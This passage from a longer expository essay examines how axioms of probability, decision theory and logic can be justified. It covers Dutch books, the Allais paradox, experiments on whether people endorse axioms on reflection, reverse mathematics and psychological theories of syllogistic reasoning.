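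The smoothness condition in Cox's theorem excludes more than it seems to. Didier Dubois and Henri Prade described a system in which "A and B" is as plausible as the less plausible of the two judgements that go into it. This rule is associative, but it can't be converted into multiplication. Cox's theorem excludes it only because the function "take the smaller" has a sharp corner, where it isn't differentiable. A defender of the theorem could give a better reason for excluding the rule. If a cancellation in the rain becomes more likely, "rain and a cancellation" should become more likely too, and under the Dubois–Prade rule it sometimes doesn't. This argument is sensible, but it relies on a judgement about a particular case.

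### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used betting to argue for the probability axioms. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which a person believes a statement S to degree 0.51 and "not S" to degree 0.51. She will therefore pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if S is true and 51 cents for one worth $1 if S is false, so buying both loses her 2 cents either way.

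| | S is true | S is false |
|---|---|---|
| First ticket pays | $1.00 | $0 |
| Second ticket pays | $0 | $1.00 |
| Price of both tickets | $1.02 | $1.02 |
| Result | −$0.02 | −$0.02 |

If her degrees of belief were 0.49 and 0.49, a bookmaker could buy both tickets from her for 98 cents, and she would again lose two cents. Only degrees that add up to 1 avoid a sure loss. The general theorem extends this result to the other probability axioms, and a converse theorem shows that someone who obeys them all is safe from such sets of bets.

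The arithmetic is correct, but the argument defines a person's degree of belief as the price at which she would buy or sell a ticket. That price may not reflect her belief if she refuses to gamble, or if she cares more about the second dollar she loses than the first. The philosopher Frederic Schick pointed out in 1986 that the argument also assumes she values a package of bets at the sum of their separate prices. A person who would pay 51 cents for either ticket alone, but notices that the pair is worth exactly $1, need not pay $1.02 for both. Assuming that prices add up is close to assuming the additivity that the argument was meant to establish.

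Another difficulty is that losing money is a practical harm, whereas the probability axioms concern what to believe. Defenders reply that the loss only illustrates an inconsistency, since the person in effect puts two different values on the same dollar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Ramsey mentioned the point only in passing, and philosophers still disagree about what he meant it to show. The reply seems reasonable to anyone who already thinks the two tickets should be priced as parts of one whole, which is the assumption Schick questioned.

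### Building a utility function from choices

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a representation theorem for choices between lotteries, meaning options with known chances of various outcomes. Write L ≽ M when a person likes L at least as much as M, L ≻ M when she prefers L, and L ~ M when she is indifferent. The expression pL + (1 − p)N stands for a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise. The axioms are:

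| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | She can compare any two lotteries. | L ≽ M or M ≽ L |
| Transitivity | Her preferences carry over along a chain. | If L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N |
| Continuity | Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one in between. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then M ~ pL + (1 − p)N for some p between 0 and 1 |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged. | For 0 < p ≤ 1, L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N |

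A utility function can be built by giving the best outcome utility 1 and the worst utility 0. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability p at which the person is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a p chance of the best outcome and a 1 − p chance of the worst. Continuity guarantees that such a p exists. For example, if the best outcome is $5 million and the worst is nothing, someone who is indifferent between $1 million for certain and a 95% chance of $5 million has a utility of 0.95 for $1 million.

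Independence then lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The lottery then offers only those two outcomes, and the total chance of the best one is the sum of each outcome's probability times its utility, which is the lottery's expected utility. The person prefers whichever lottery has the greater chance of the best outcome, so she chooses as if she were maximising expected utility. The resulting utility scale is fixed except for its zero and unit, which can be changed as they are when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit.

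The proof assumes that a person treats a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall chances. Continuity is also a stronger assumption than it looks. It implies that if she prefers getting $10 to getting nothing, and getting nothing to being killed, she would accept some sufficiently small chance of death for the chance of $10. Many people deny this at first, though most of them accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to save a few dollars.

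The theorem describes a person's preferences but doesn't show that they are good, and inferring what she values from her actual choices is a separate problem. The theorem also requires the probabilities to be given in advance. The statistician Leonard Savage removed that requirement in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). His theorem starts from preferences between acts, whose outcomes depend on the state of the world, and derives a probability for each event and a utility for each outcome. His conditions, too, require a rich supply of possibilities, and Halpern notes that Savage appealed to an endless series of coin tosses to provide them.

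Savage's counterpart to independence is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same outcome whenever an event E does not occur, a person's preference between them should depend only on what happens if E occurs. In symbols, suppose f and g agree outside E, f′ and g′ agree outside E, and inside E, f′ matches f and g′ matches g. Then f ≽ g exactly when f′ ≽ g′.

### The Allais choices and Savage's correction

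Maurice Allais's choices, which many people make in a way that conflicts with independence, are easiest to analyse as draws from a box of 100 numbered tickets:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

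The common pattern is to choose A over B and D over C. Write u(5), u(1) and u(0) for the utilities of $5 million, $1 million and nothing. For someone who maximises expected utility, preferring A to B means that

u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.89 u(1) + 0.01 u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11 u(1) > 0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0).

Preferring D to C means that

0.10 u(5) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(1) + 0.89 u(0),

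and subtracting 0.89 u(0) leaves

0.10 u(5) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(1).

This is the reverse of the earlier inequality, so no utilities fit both choices, however cautious the person is.

The conflict with independence holds whatever the utilities are. Let P be $1 million for certain, and let Q be a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives an 11% chance of P and B an 11% chance of Q, each with an 89% chance of $1 million otherwise. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that the 89% chance is of nothing. By independence, anyone who prefers P to Q should choose A and C, and anyone who prefers Q to P should choose B and D. The woman who was indifferent between $1 million and a 95% chance of $5 million would choose A, with an expected utility of 0.95 against 0.9455 for B, and C, with 0.1045 against 0.10 for D.

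When Allais put problems of this kind to Savage in Paris in 1952, Savage made the common choices. He later laid out the options by ticket number and saw that only the first eleven tickets could matter, and that on those tickets the two choices are identical. He still preferred the certain prize in the first choice, so he reversed his answer to the second and wrote that he had "corrected an error". He compared himself to a man who is tempted to order a radio with a new car. The blog post *the noble savage* (2010) quotes the passage, in which the man realises that if he already had the car he would never pay $93.85 for the radio.

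Allais was not persuaded. A person who chooses B and wins nothing has given up a certain million, whereas one who chooses D and wins nothing has given up only an 11% chance of a million. On this view, the tickets Savage ignored matter because they determine whether a safe option was available. Heukelom (2014), in *A history of the Allais paradox*, traces the disagreement to different ideas of what an axiom is. Allais treated each axiom as an empirical claim that observations could refute directly, while Savage treated axioms as general characterisations. If Heukelom is right, more examples of the common pattern would not have settled their disagreement.

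Savage's principle faces another challenge when the odds are unknown. Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) concerns uncertainties to which people may be unable to assign numerical probabilities. In his best-known example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first preference implies that the probability of black is below 1/3, and the second implies that it is above 1/3. These people may dislike unknown odds. If so, no single number captures their belief about black, although Cox's first condition also requires one.

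### Do people accept the axioms on reflection?

Savage's change of mind suggests testing whether people who break an axiom would take back their choices once they understood it. If they would, they might still accept the axiom as a norm. MacCrimmon (1968), in *Descriptive and Normative Implications of the Decision-Theory Postulates*, was among the first to try this. He gave people decisions likely to produce violations, discussed the violations with them and let them change their answers. Later researchers count this among the studies in which people often moved towards the axioms, but criticise such early work for small samples, weak incentives and the experimenter's part in guiding the conversation.

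Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky obtained a different result in 1974. They gave 29 subjects the Allais problem, showed them written arguments for and against the choices, and asked them to choose again. Few changed their minds, and the violations persisted. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but researchers at the University of Osnabrück recently repeated the test with 147 subjects and real payments. Subjects who had violated the sure-thing principle read Savage's argument, and the rest read Allais's. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to obeying the principle, while 33 of the other 87 subjects switched to violating it, so the total number of violators barely changed, from 60 to 61. Before the arguments, violations were spread fairly evenly between Allais's pattern and its opposite, B with C. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violators followed Allais's pattern.

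In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people about the axioms before asking them to choose between lotteries. Their main sample was 110 people, mostly Ohio State University students. They presented six axioms as general rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, subjects decided whether to let it choose for them or to choose for themselves, and this decision could affect their pay. Subjects then faced 33 lottery problems designed to provoke violations of the axioms. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had selected and their lottery choices, and could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave the conflict alone.

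Subjects selected the axioms about 85% of the time. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered each axiom's opposite, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you prefer C to A". Subjects selected these about 10% of the time. Selecting an axiom did not make subjects more likely to obey it. Across 468 conflicts between a selected axiom and their lottery choices, they changed the choices to fit the axiom in 47% of cases, dropped the axiom in 13% and left the conflict unresolved in 37%.

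The figures for independence are much less favourable to Savage:

| Sample and rule | Conflicts | Changed the lotteries | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Laboratory, its opposite | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Online, independence | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Online, its opposite | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

The online figures come from a second experiment with 500 people. Those who had selected the opposite of independence revised their choices to match it exactly as often as others revised theirs to match independence. So the revisions may partly reflect a general willingness to follow whatever rule one has picked, or confusion about what the rule implies.

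Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people treated violations of transitivity and of the independence of irrelevant alternatives as mistakes. The second of these, which is separate from the independence axiom, says that removing an option nobody chose should not change the choice among the rest. They found no such evidence for the independence axiom or the other three. Their own experiment, with 451 people, confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, though with smaller effects. They suggest that people may fail to see how a complex axiom applies to their choices even when someone points it out.

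Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design. They left out the opposite rules, which might have made the real axioms look better by comparison, and let subjects revise all their choices, including those that broke no rule. They also chose lotteries that give a person some reason to break an axiom. One pair, in euros, was:

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
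|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | 0 | 30 | 9 | 0 |
| Second lottery | 9 | 9 | 0 | 30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, and the first has a 62% chance of at least €9 against 58% for the second. The first is better by the axiom of stochastic dominance, which favours the lottery with the higher chance of reaching each amount. But if the outcome falls in the last column, someone who chose the first lottery gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. Across four axioms, nearly 70% of the violations that Herweg and colleagues could classify clearly were intentional, meaning that the subject kept breaking the axiom and in the end did not endorse it. Stochastic dominance was the only axiom for which intentional violations did not outnumber mistakes.

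These results are less contradictory than they look. Nielsen and Rehbeck's main figure pools six axioms, and people seem to accept some of them much more readily than others. Their subjects also saw the axioms as abstract rules, with no arguments against them, while Slovic and Tversky's subjects read arguments about particular gambles. People can find a general rule attractive and still reject what it implies in a case where they expect to feel regret. There is fairly good evidence that people accept transitivity on reflection, but only weak evidence that they accept independence, which the expected utility formula depends on.

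Better experiments might show more precisely which axioms people accept, but acceptance would not make an axiom right. Someone would still have to decide, as part of reflective equilibrium, whether a person's revised judgments count for more than her initial ones, and whether a general rule should give way when it conflicts with a judgment about a particular case.

### More evident than the model, or the model again?

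Defenders of representation theorems think the conditions are easier to judge than the model they support. Few people have any opinion about whether to maximise a probability-weighted sum of utilities, and someone might reasonably ask why she should judge options by that sum rather than by their worst possible outcomes. But she can understand transitivity and the sure-thing principle and test them against examples. If she accepts each condition, the proof gives her a reason to accept a formula she may have doubted.

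Critics reply that the conditions only restate the model. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, a person satisfies the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents her choices by its expected value, so any reason to doubt the formula is also a reason to doubt at least one axiom. Independence in particular is close to the claim that a lottery's value is a weighted sum, since the parts that two lotteries share cancel out when their weighted sums are compared. Allais rejected the idea that a rational person must ignore those shared parts when choosing.

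The critics are right that the theorems can't give the model more support than the conditions already have, but dividing a formula into separate conditions is still useful. The theorem lets someone who makes the common Allais choices reject independence alone and keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, where before she could say only that expected utility theory felt wrong. Economists have built alternative theories of choice this way. The division also reveals conditions that are there because the proofs need them, such as Cox's smoothness and Paris's endless supply of judgements, and that nobody would propose as principles of rationality.

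The model is also less unique than it may appear. The person whose plausibilities are squares of probabilities combines them by different rules, but her scale and the usual one describe the same beliefs. Cox's theorem shows that her beliefs could be described by probabilities, but gives no reason to think that she reasons with them. This is a serious limitation for a descriptive account of reasoning. A normative account doesn't need to show that people reason with probabilities, but it does need some reason to accept the conditions. Critics of independence look for that reason by reversing the direction of the proof, starting with the verdicts they accept and asking which conditions those verdicts require.

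## Working backwards from accepted conclusions to axioms

Mathematicians have also worked backwards to axioms from results they trust. Bertrand Russell described the approach in a paper he read to the Cambridge Mathematical Club in March 1907. Textbooks state axioms and then deduce theorems. Russell thought this was the right order for presenting mathematics, but usually not the order in which people come to know it. People were sure that 1 + 1 = 2 long before anyone proposed axioms for arithmetic. When Russell and Alfred North Whitehead later derived it from logical axioms in *Principia Mathematica*, the proof came hundreds of pages into the book. Readers would have rejected the axioms if they had given some other answer.

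In Russell's regressive method, a mathematician begins with statements she is confident of, looks for simpler premises that imply them, and believes the premises because their consequences are true. Russell wrote that "the inferring of premises from consequences is the essence of induction", so on his view axioms get their support in much the same way as laws of physics.

Russell had good reason not to rely on axioms being obvious. Ash and Clarke-Doane explain in *Intuition and Observation* that he had hoped to deduce mathematics from indubitable laws of logic, but found that even the apparently harmless principle that every property determines a set leads to a contradiction. The set of all sets that are not members of themselves would be a member of itself if and only if it were not. His system also needed axioms that hardly anyone found self-evident, including one that there are infinitely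 many things.

However, true consequences alone don't single out a set of axioms, because William Craig's repetitive axioms have them too. Mathematicians using Russell's method must therefore also prefer premises that are few, simple or illuminating, and they have to judge which premises those are.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic reasons

Under the axiom of choice, any collection of non-empty sets has a function that picks one member from each set. For infinitely many pairs of shoes, the rule "take the left shoe" defines such a function. For infinitely many pairs of identical socks there is no such rule, so the function's existence rests on the axiom. Ernst Zermelo used the axiom in a 1904 proof, and Henri Poincaré and Émile Borel were among those who objected.

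Zermelo replied in 1908 that mathematicians had long used the axiom of choice without stating it, which he took as a sign that it was self-evident. He also argued that it was "necessary for science", because without it mathematicians could not settle elementary questions, such as whether one of any two sets is always at least as large as the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reverse Mathematics* (2024), later work bore out this second argument by showing that, given the other standard axioms of set theory, the comparability of any two sets in size implies the axiom of choice.

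Kurt Gödel endorsed Russell's comparison with physics in 1944 and developed it in 1947. He suggested that a new axiom might have so many verifiable consequences, and provide such powerful methods for solving problems, that mathematicians should accept it even if it did not seem necessary in itself. He called a consequence verifiable if mathematicians could already prove it without the axiom, but only with much more difficulty. New axioms mattered because his incompleteness theorems implied that the existing ones would always leave some questions open.

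The philosopher Penelope Maddy calls these two kinds of support intrinsic and extrinsic, and Zermelo gave one of each. An intrinsic reason comes from the content of the axiom, for example that it is self-evident or belongs to the concept of a set. An extrinsic reason comes from what the axiom allows mathematicians to prove.

Intrinsic reasons may settle less than they seem to. Some philosophers hold that it is part of the meaning of "set" that no set is a member of itself. Ash and Clarke-Doane reply that we could still ask whether there are "shmets", which are like sets except that they may contain themselves. Some linguists and computer scientists already use theories of such objects. If there are shmets, the intrinsic reason settles only how to use the word "set".

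Extrinsic reasons depend on which consequences people accept. The axiom of choice also implies the Banach–Tarski theorem, by which one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Russell's method does not determine how a mathematician should respond. She could treat the theorem as evidence against the axiom, or conclude that her intuitions about volume do not apply to such strange pieces. She could also adopt a weaker axiom of choice that applies only to countable collections, whose members one can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

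### Reverse mathematics

A consequence that everyone accepts may follow from many different axioms, some much stronger than necessary. Reverse mathematics, a branch of logic that Harvey Friedman founded in the 1970s, addresses this problem by proving the axiom from the theorem as well as the theorem from the axiom. It is the closest thing we have to a formal procedure for finding axioms.

In Euclidean geometry, for example, the parallel postulate and Pythagoras's theorem imply each other, given the other postulates. Anyone who accepts the theorem and the other postulates is therefore committed to the parallel postulate. The other postulates act as the base theory, the weak system one assumes while testing what else a result needs.

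The procedure has four steps:

1. Fix a base theory.
2. Take an accepted theorem that the base theory cannot prove.
3. Prove the theorem from the base theory and a candidate axiom.
4. Prove the candidate axiom from the base theory and the theorem.

The last step, called the reversal, removes the inductive leap in Russell's method. If it succeeds, every system that includes the base theory and proves the theorem also proves the axiom, so no weaker axiom would be enough. The second step matters because a base theory that proved both statements would trivially prove them equivalent.

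The usual base theory is called RCA₀, after its "recursive comprehension axiom". Its language refers only to whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Its axioms cover basic arithmetic and a limited form of mathematical induction. They also guarantee that a set exists if a computer program could decide its membership, possibly by consulting sets already known to exist.

### One equivalence in both directions

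The Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem states that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a subsequence that converges. For example, the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, ... does not converge, but its subsequence 0, 0, 0, ... does. *Subsystems of Second Order Arithmetic* (Simpson, 2006) proves that over RCA₀ the theorem is equivalent to an axiom called arithmetical comprehension. Under this axiom, the whole numbers that meet a condition form a set if the condition uses only arithmetic, logic, sets already given, and "every number" or "some number". The condition may not use "every set" or "some set".

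To prove the theorem from the axiom, take a sequence whose terms all lie between 0 and 1, and cut that interval in half. At least one half contains infinitely many terms. Keep the left half if it contains infinitely many, and otherwise keep the right. Repeat this with the half you kept, and so on. Picking one term from each interval, always further along the sequence, gives a subsequence that converges, because the intervals shrink to a point.

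The hard step is deciding which half to keep. The left half contains infinitely many terms exactly when, for every position in the sequence, some later term lies in that half. In general, no program can determine this by inspecting terms one at a time. But the condition refers only to numbers and the given sequence, so arithmetical comprehension provides the set of all intervals that contain infinitely many terms. The rest of the construction only requires checking which intervals are in that set.

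For the reversal, we assume the theorem and try to obtain a set that no program can decide. The standard example is the set of computer programs that eventually stop. Number the programs 1, 2, 3 and so on. At stage k, run the first k programs for k steps each, and add up 1/2ⁿ for every program n that has stopped. Suppose that only programs 1 and 3 ever stop, after 5 and 40 steps:

| Stage | Programs that have stopped | Sum |
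|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | none | 0 |
| 5–39 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 40 onwards | 1 and 3 | 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8 |

A program can calculate the sum at each stage, so RCA₀ proves that this sequence exists. The sums never decrease and never exceed 1, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence has a limit. Because the sums never decrease, the whole sequence has the same limit, which here is 5/8.

Anyone given the limit can work out which programs stop. Program 2, for example, would add 1/4 to the sum if it stopped. To find out whether it does, we wait until the sum is less than 1/4 below the limit, which happens at stage 5, when the sum is 1/2. Program 2 has not stopped by then, and if it stopped later, the sum would rise to at least 3/4, which is above the limit. So it never stops. The same test works for every program. The set of programs that stop is therefore decidable given the limit, so RCA₀ proves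 that the set exists. Repeating the argument for programs that can consult the sets already obtained gives the sets defined by more complicated arithmetical conditions.

RCA₀ cannot prove the theorem by itself, so the equivalence isn't trivial. All of RCA₀'s axioms would be true if computable sets were the only sets. In that case, the sequence of sums for all actual programs would still exist, but its limit would not, because the limit would let us decide which programs stop.

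Simpson and his students investigated hundreds of theorems in this way. A great many turned out to be either provable in RCA₀ or equivalent over it to one of only four stronger systems, even when they came from different parts of mathematics. An axiom such as arithmetical comprehension therefore has support that Craig's axioms lack, because it is a single general principle equivalent to many apparently unrelated theorems.

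### Choices made before the proof

A machine could check both directions of the equivalence line by line, but it would need to be given the base theory, the theorem and the candidate axiom. The procedure includes no guidance on where to look for candidates. Every theorem is equivalent to itself, so Simpson asks for the weakest "natural" system that proves it, but he gives no formal test for naturalness. Two of the four stronger systems came into use because many theorems fell into gaps between the others, and some theorems still fall into gaps. According to one version of Ramsey's theorem, however we colour the pairs of whole numbers with two colours, some infinite set of numbers has all its pairs in one colour. This result is not provable in RCA₀ and is not equivalent to any of the four stronger systems.

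Choosing the base theory also takes judgement. A much stronger system, such as ordinary set theory, proves the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem outright, so it cannot show which axioms the theorem needs. RCA₀ is weak but not neutral, because it uses classical logic, including the law that every statement is either true or false. Constructivists, who accept a mathematical object only if they have a way to construct it, reject that law.

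The equivalence does not show that the theorem is true, either. Some constructivists hold that a computer could carry out every constructive process. For them the limit of the sums does not exist, so they can use the same proof to reject both the theorem and the axiom. Someone who accepts the theorem has to accept the axiom, but only because she judged the theorem true before the procedure started.

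Finally, someone has to translate the theorem into the formal language. RCA₀ has no real numbers among its basic objects, so Simpson represents each real number by a sequence of fractions that approach it, and represents the fractions by whole numbers. The most familiar definition requires only that the fractions get arbitrarily close to one another. It works badly in RCA₀, so he also requires them to do so at a fixed rate. The two definitions are equivalent if we assume arithmetical comprehension, but the purpose is to find out whether the theorem requires that assumption.

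Small changes in a theorem's wording can also change which axiom it is equivalent to. According to König's lemma, an infinite tree has an infinite path if each point has only finitely many branches. This is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension. If we restrict the lemma to trees with a known limit on the number of branches at each point, it is equivalent to a weaker axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Both versions are reasonable ways to make the informal idea precise.

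### What everyday reasoning would need

To use this procedure for everyday inference or morals, we would need a large stock of agreed conclusions, a precise language for them and a weak base theory that nearly everyone accepts. Some philosophers doubt that even mathematics has such a stock of agreed conclusions. Ash and Clarke-Doane argue that scientists who disagree about theories usually agree about observations, whereas researchers in the foundations of mathematics disagree about the intuitions that axioms are meant to systematise. They quote Doron Zeilberger, who denies that every whole number has a successor, and Edward Nelson, who distrusted mathematical induction.

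Their evidence is a collection of quotations, not a survey, and most of it concerns strong claims about infinite sets. They also grant that, in practice, mathematicians agree remarkably well about what follows from the standard axioms. This agreement is enough for reverse mathematics, because people who disagree about whether to accept the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem can still agree on what it is equivalent to, provided they accept RCA₀. Zeilberger would not accept RCA₀, since its axioms imply that every number has a successor.

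Presumably everyone accepts some everyday inferences, such as inferring "it is raining" from "it is raining and cold". But ordinary language is hard to translate into logic. By the truth table for the simplified conditional ⊃, "the moon is not made of cheese" implies "the moon is made of cheese ⊃ pigs can fly". Most people would reject this inference if "if ... then" replaced the symbol. The fault could be in either the logic or the translation, and logicians still disagree about what "if" means. Mathematicians avoid the problem by agreeing to use "if" in the simplified sense.

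Another disadvantage of moral judgements is that the ones people are surest of often concern particular cases. A general axiom can follow from the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem because the theorem is about every bounded sequence. Suppose we agree that it is wrong to break a promise to a friend in order to go to a better party, but right to break a lunch appointment to save a drowning child. "Keep promises unless a life is at stake" fits both judgements, and so does "keep promises unless breaking them does far more good". Neither principle follows from the two cases, and adding more cases would not make one follow unless a general premise connected them. So we cannot get a reversal from such judgements alone, and we are left with Russell's inductive method. Nelson Goodman used a similar idea for induction and John Rawls for ethics, and both allowed principles and judgements to change.

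General statements that most people accept are easier to find for belief and choice, such as that nobody should accept bets that are certain to lose money overall. The Dutch book theorem and its converse link this last statement to the probability axioms in both directions. This looks like a successful reversal, with the assumptions about betting as its base theory. But if Frederic Schick's objection to those assumptions is right, the base theory already comes close to containing one of the axioms, and the equivalence shows little.

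Transitivity is another general statement that people seem to accept on reflection, but they agree less about the independence axiom. People probably agree on too few general statements to support axioms for everyday reasoning as a whole. But particular judgements are plentiful, because people make them whenever they draw a conclusion or choose between options, and a program can search a record of them for rules that fit.

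## Inferring rules of reasoning from what people do

Psychologists have recorded people's inferences for over a century. *Theories of the Syllogism* (Khemlani and Johnson-Laird, 2012) traces the practice to 1908, when Gustav Störring studied how four people solved various reasoning problems. Later experimenters gave premises to larger groups and recorded which conclusions people drew or accepted. Someone who wants descriptive axioms can look for a system of rules that reproduces these inferences, including the mistakes.

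### Mental logic

One hypothesis is that people reason with rules much like those in a logic textbook. Martin Braine and David O'Brien developed a theory of this kind, known as mental logic. Lance Rips developed another and turned it into a computer program called PSYCOP, which he described in 1994. Rips assumed that a person facing a problem builds a short proof in working memory, using steps that she "recognizes as intuitively sound".

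The rules come from natural deduction. *Deductive reasoning* (2010) lists typical ones, such as inferring "B" from "A and B", or from "A or B" together with "not A". Theorists did not adopt every valid rule. Inferring "A or B" from "A" is valid, but most people would find it odd to conclude from "it is raining" that it is raining or the moon is made of cheese. Braine left this rule out and kept rules that people seem to apply almost without error. He therefore had to judge which inferences were basic before anyone could test the whole system.

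The rules also need a procedure for applying them. Lea, O'Brien and colleagues (1990), in *Predicting propositional logic inferences in text comprehension*, describe Braine's model as a set of inference schemas and a routine for using them. Without some restriction, a program could go from "A" and "B" to "A and B", then to "A and B and A", and never stop. PSYCOP has forward rules, which draw conclusions from the premises, and backward rules, which work from the conclusion to statements that would be enough to prove it. Rips prevented endless inference by letting rules that lengthen a sentence run only backwards.

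Suppose someone has to decide whether "if the kettle is on, the lights go out" follows from these premises:

- If the kettle is on, the fuse blows.
- If the fuse blows, the lights go out.

Modus ponens can't be used yet, because neither premise states that the kettle is on or that the fuse blows. PSYCOP therefore begins with the conclusion:

1. To prove an "if ... then" statement, suppose the "if" part and try to prove the "then" part. So suppose that the kettle is on. The goal is now "the lights go out".
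2. By modus ponens, the fuse blows.
3. By modus ponens again, the lights go out, which was the goal.
4. Drop the supposition and conclude that if the kettle is on, the lights go out.

To compare the program with people, Rips assumed that a person sometimes overlooks a rule, fails to retrieve it or carries it out badly. Suppose that on any given problem a person has a 0.95 chance of being able to use modus ponens and a 0.8 chance of being able to use the supposition rule. If these chances are independent, 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so about 76% of people should find the proof above, compared with 95% for a problem that needs only modus ponens. Rips estimated the chances from the same answers he wanted to explain. A good fit therefore shows that some set of probabilities reproduces the pattern of difficulty, which is weaker evidence than predicting the pattern in advance.

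The theory does explain why people accept modus ponens more often than modus tollens, the rule that allows the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". PSYCOP has no separate rule for modus tollens, so a reasoner has to suppose A, derive B and notice the contradiction with "not B". Cariani and Rips, in *Conditionals, Context, and the Suppression Effect*, cite a review in which 89% to 100% of adults accepted modus ponens, depending on the study, while 41% to 81% accepted modus tollens.

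PSYCOP takes the logical form of the premises as input, so a person must first translate them from ordinary English. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird point out that no algorithm exists for extracting a sentence's logical form, because it often depends on the context in which someone says the sentence.

### Models and probabilities

Much of the evidence concerns syllogisms, arguments with two premises that each use "all", "some", "none" or "some ... not". One of the hardest has these premises:

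- All of the bakers are artists.
- None of the chemists is a baker.

Across six experiments, 79% of responses were "none of the chemists is an artist" or "none of the artists is a chemist". Both are wrong, because a chemist could be an artist without being a baker. The correct conclusion, that some of the artists, namely the bakers, are not chemists, made up only 1% of responses. PSYCOP can prove this conclusion, and its rules for this problem are complicated enough to make failure likely, but it doesn't predict which wrong conclusion people will draw.

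In Philip Johnson-Laird's theory of mental models, people imagine a situation in which the premises are true and draw a conclusion from it. Here someone might picture a few bakers who are artists and, separately, a few chemists. No chemist in this picture is an artist, so she concludes that no chemists are artists. To find the mistake, she would have to imagine another picture in which a chemist is an artist but not a baker. The theory implies that problems with several possible pictures are harder than problems with only one, and experiments support this.

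Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford explained the same error in 1999 without assuming that people attempt a deduction. They ranked quantifiers from most to least informative: all, most, few, some, none, some ... not. In their account, people give the conclusion the quantifier of the less informative premise, which here is "none". If that premise begins with one of the terms the conclusion has to connect, the conclusion begins with that term too. These two rules yield "none of the chemists is an artist", the most common answer, at 53%. Chater and Oaksford regard such shortcuts as sensible for everyday reasoning about what is probable, and think people carry them over into the laboratory.

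Khemlani and Johnson-Laird tested seven theories against those six experiments, which came from Italy and the United States and had between 20 and 56 participants each. Every experiment covered all 64 possible pairs of premises. Participants could draw any of eight conclusions or answer that nothing followed. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird counted a response as common if at least 16% of participants gave it. They then checked whether each theory predicted the common responses and excluded the others. Five of the theories did as follows:

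| Theory | Common responses predicted | Other responses excluded | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal models | 63% | 90% | 84% |
| Illicit conversion | 44% | 93% | 83% |
| Mental models | 95% | 74% | 78% |
| PSYCOP | 44% | 85% | 77% |
| Probability heuristics (Chater and Oaksford) | 52% | 79% | 73% |

In the verbal models theory, people keep rewording the premises to themselves until a conclusion occurs to them. In the illicit conversion theory, they read "all A are B" as if it also meant "all B are A".

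The overall scores look better than they are, because the three columns imply that only about a fifth of the possible responses were common. A theory that predicted no responses would therefore score about 80%, more than PSYCOP does. The theory of mental models predicts almost every common response, but partly because it predicts so many responses. The test may also be unfair to theories about which conclusions are most probable, since it gives equal weight to every conclusion a theory allows. Khemlani and Johnson-Laird concluded that none of the theories is correct, including Johnson-Laird's own, and called the existence of twelve theories in one small field "a small disaster".

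### When an added premise removes a conclusion

If people have any rule of inference, modus ponens seems the most likely candidate. In 1989 Ruth Byrne told participants that if a student has an essay to write, she will study late in the library, and that she has an essay to write. Almost everyone accepted the conclusion that she will study late in the library. When Byrne added the premise "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", only 38% accepted the same conclusion. In classical logic, adding premises never makes a valid argument invalid. Cariani and Rips collected later experiments and found that typically about half of participants accepted such arguments, even when the instructions asked what follows from the premises.

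The effect depends on the content of the added premise. "If she has a textbook to read, she will study late in the library" has the same form as the premise about the library's opening hours, but premises like it hardly reduce acceptance. Byrne concluded that people do not apply a rule that depends only on form, and she favoured mental models. Defenders of mental logic replied that the premise about opening hours makes people doubt the first conditional, and that nobody should apply modus ponens to a premise they doubt. Chan and Chua (1994), in *Suppression of Valid Inferences*, argue that neither side explains the effect adequately.

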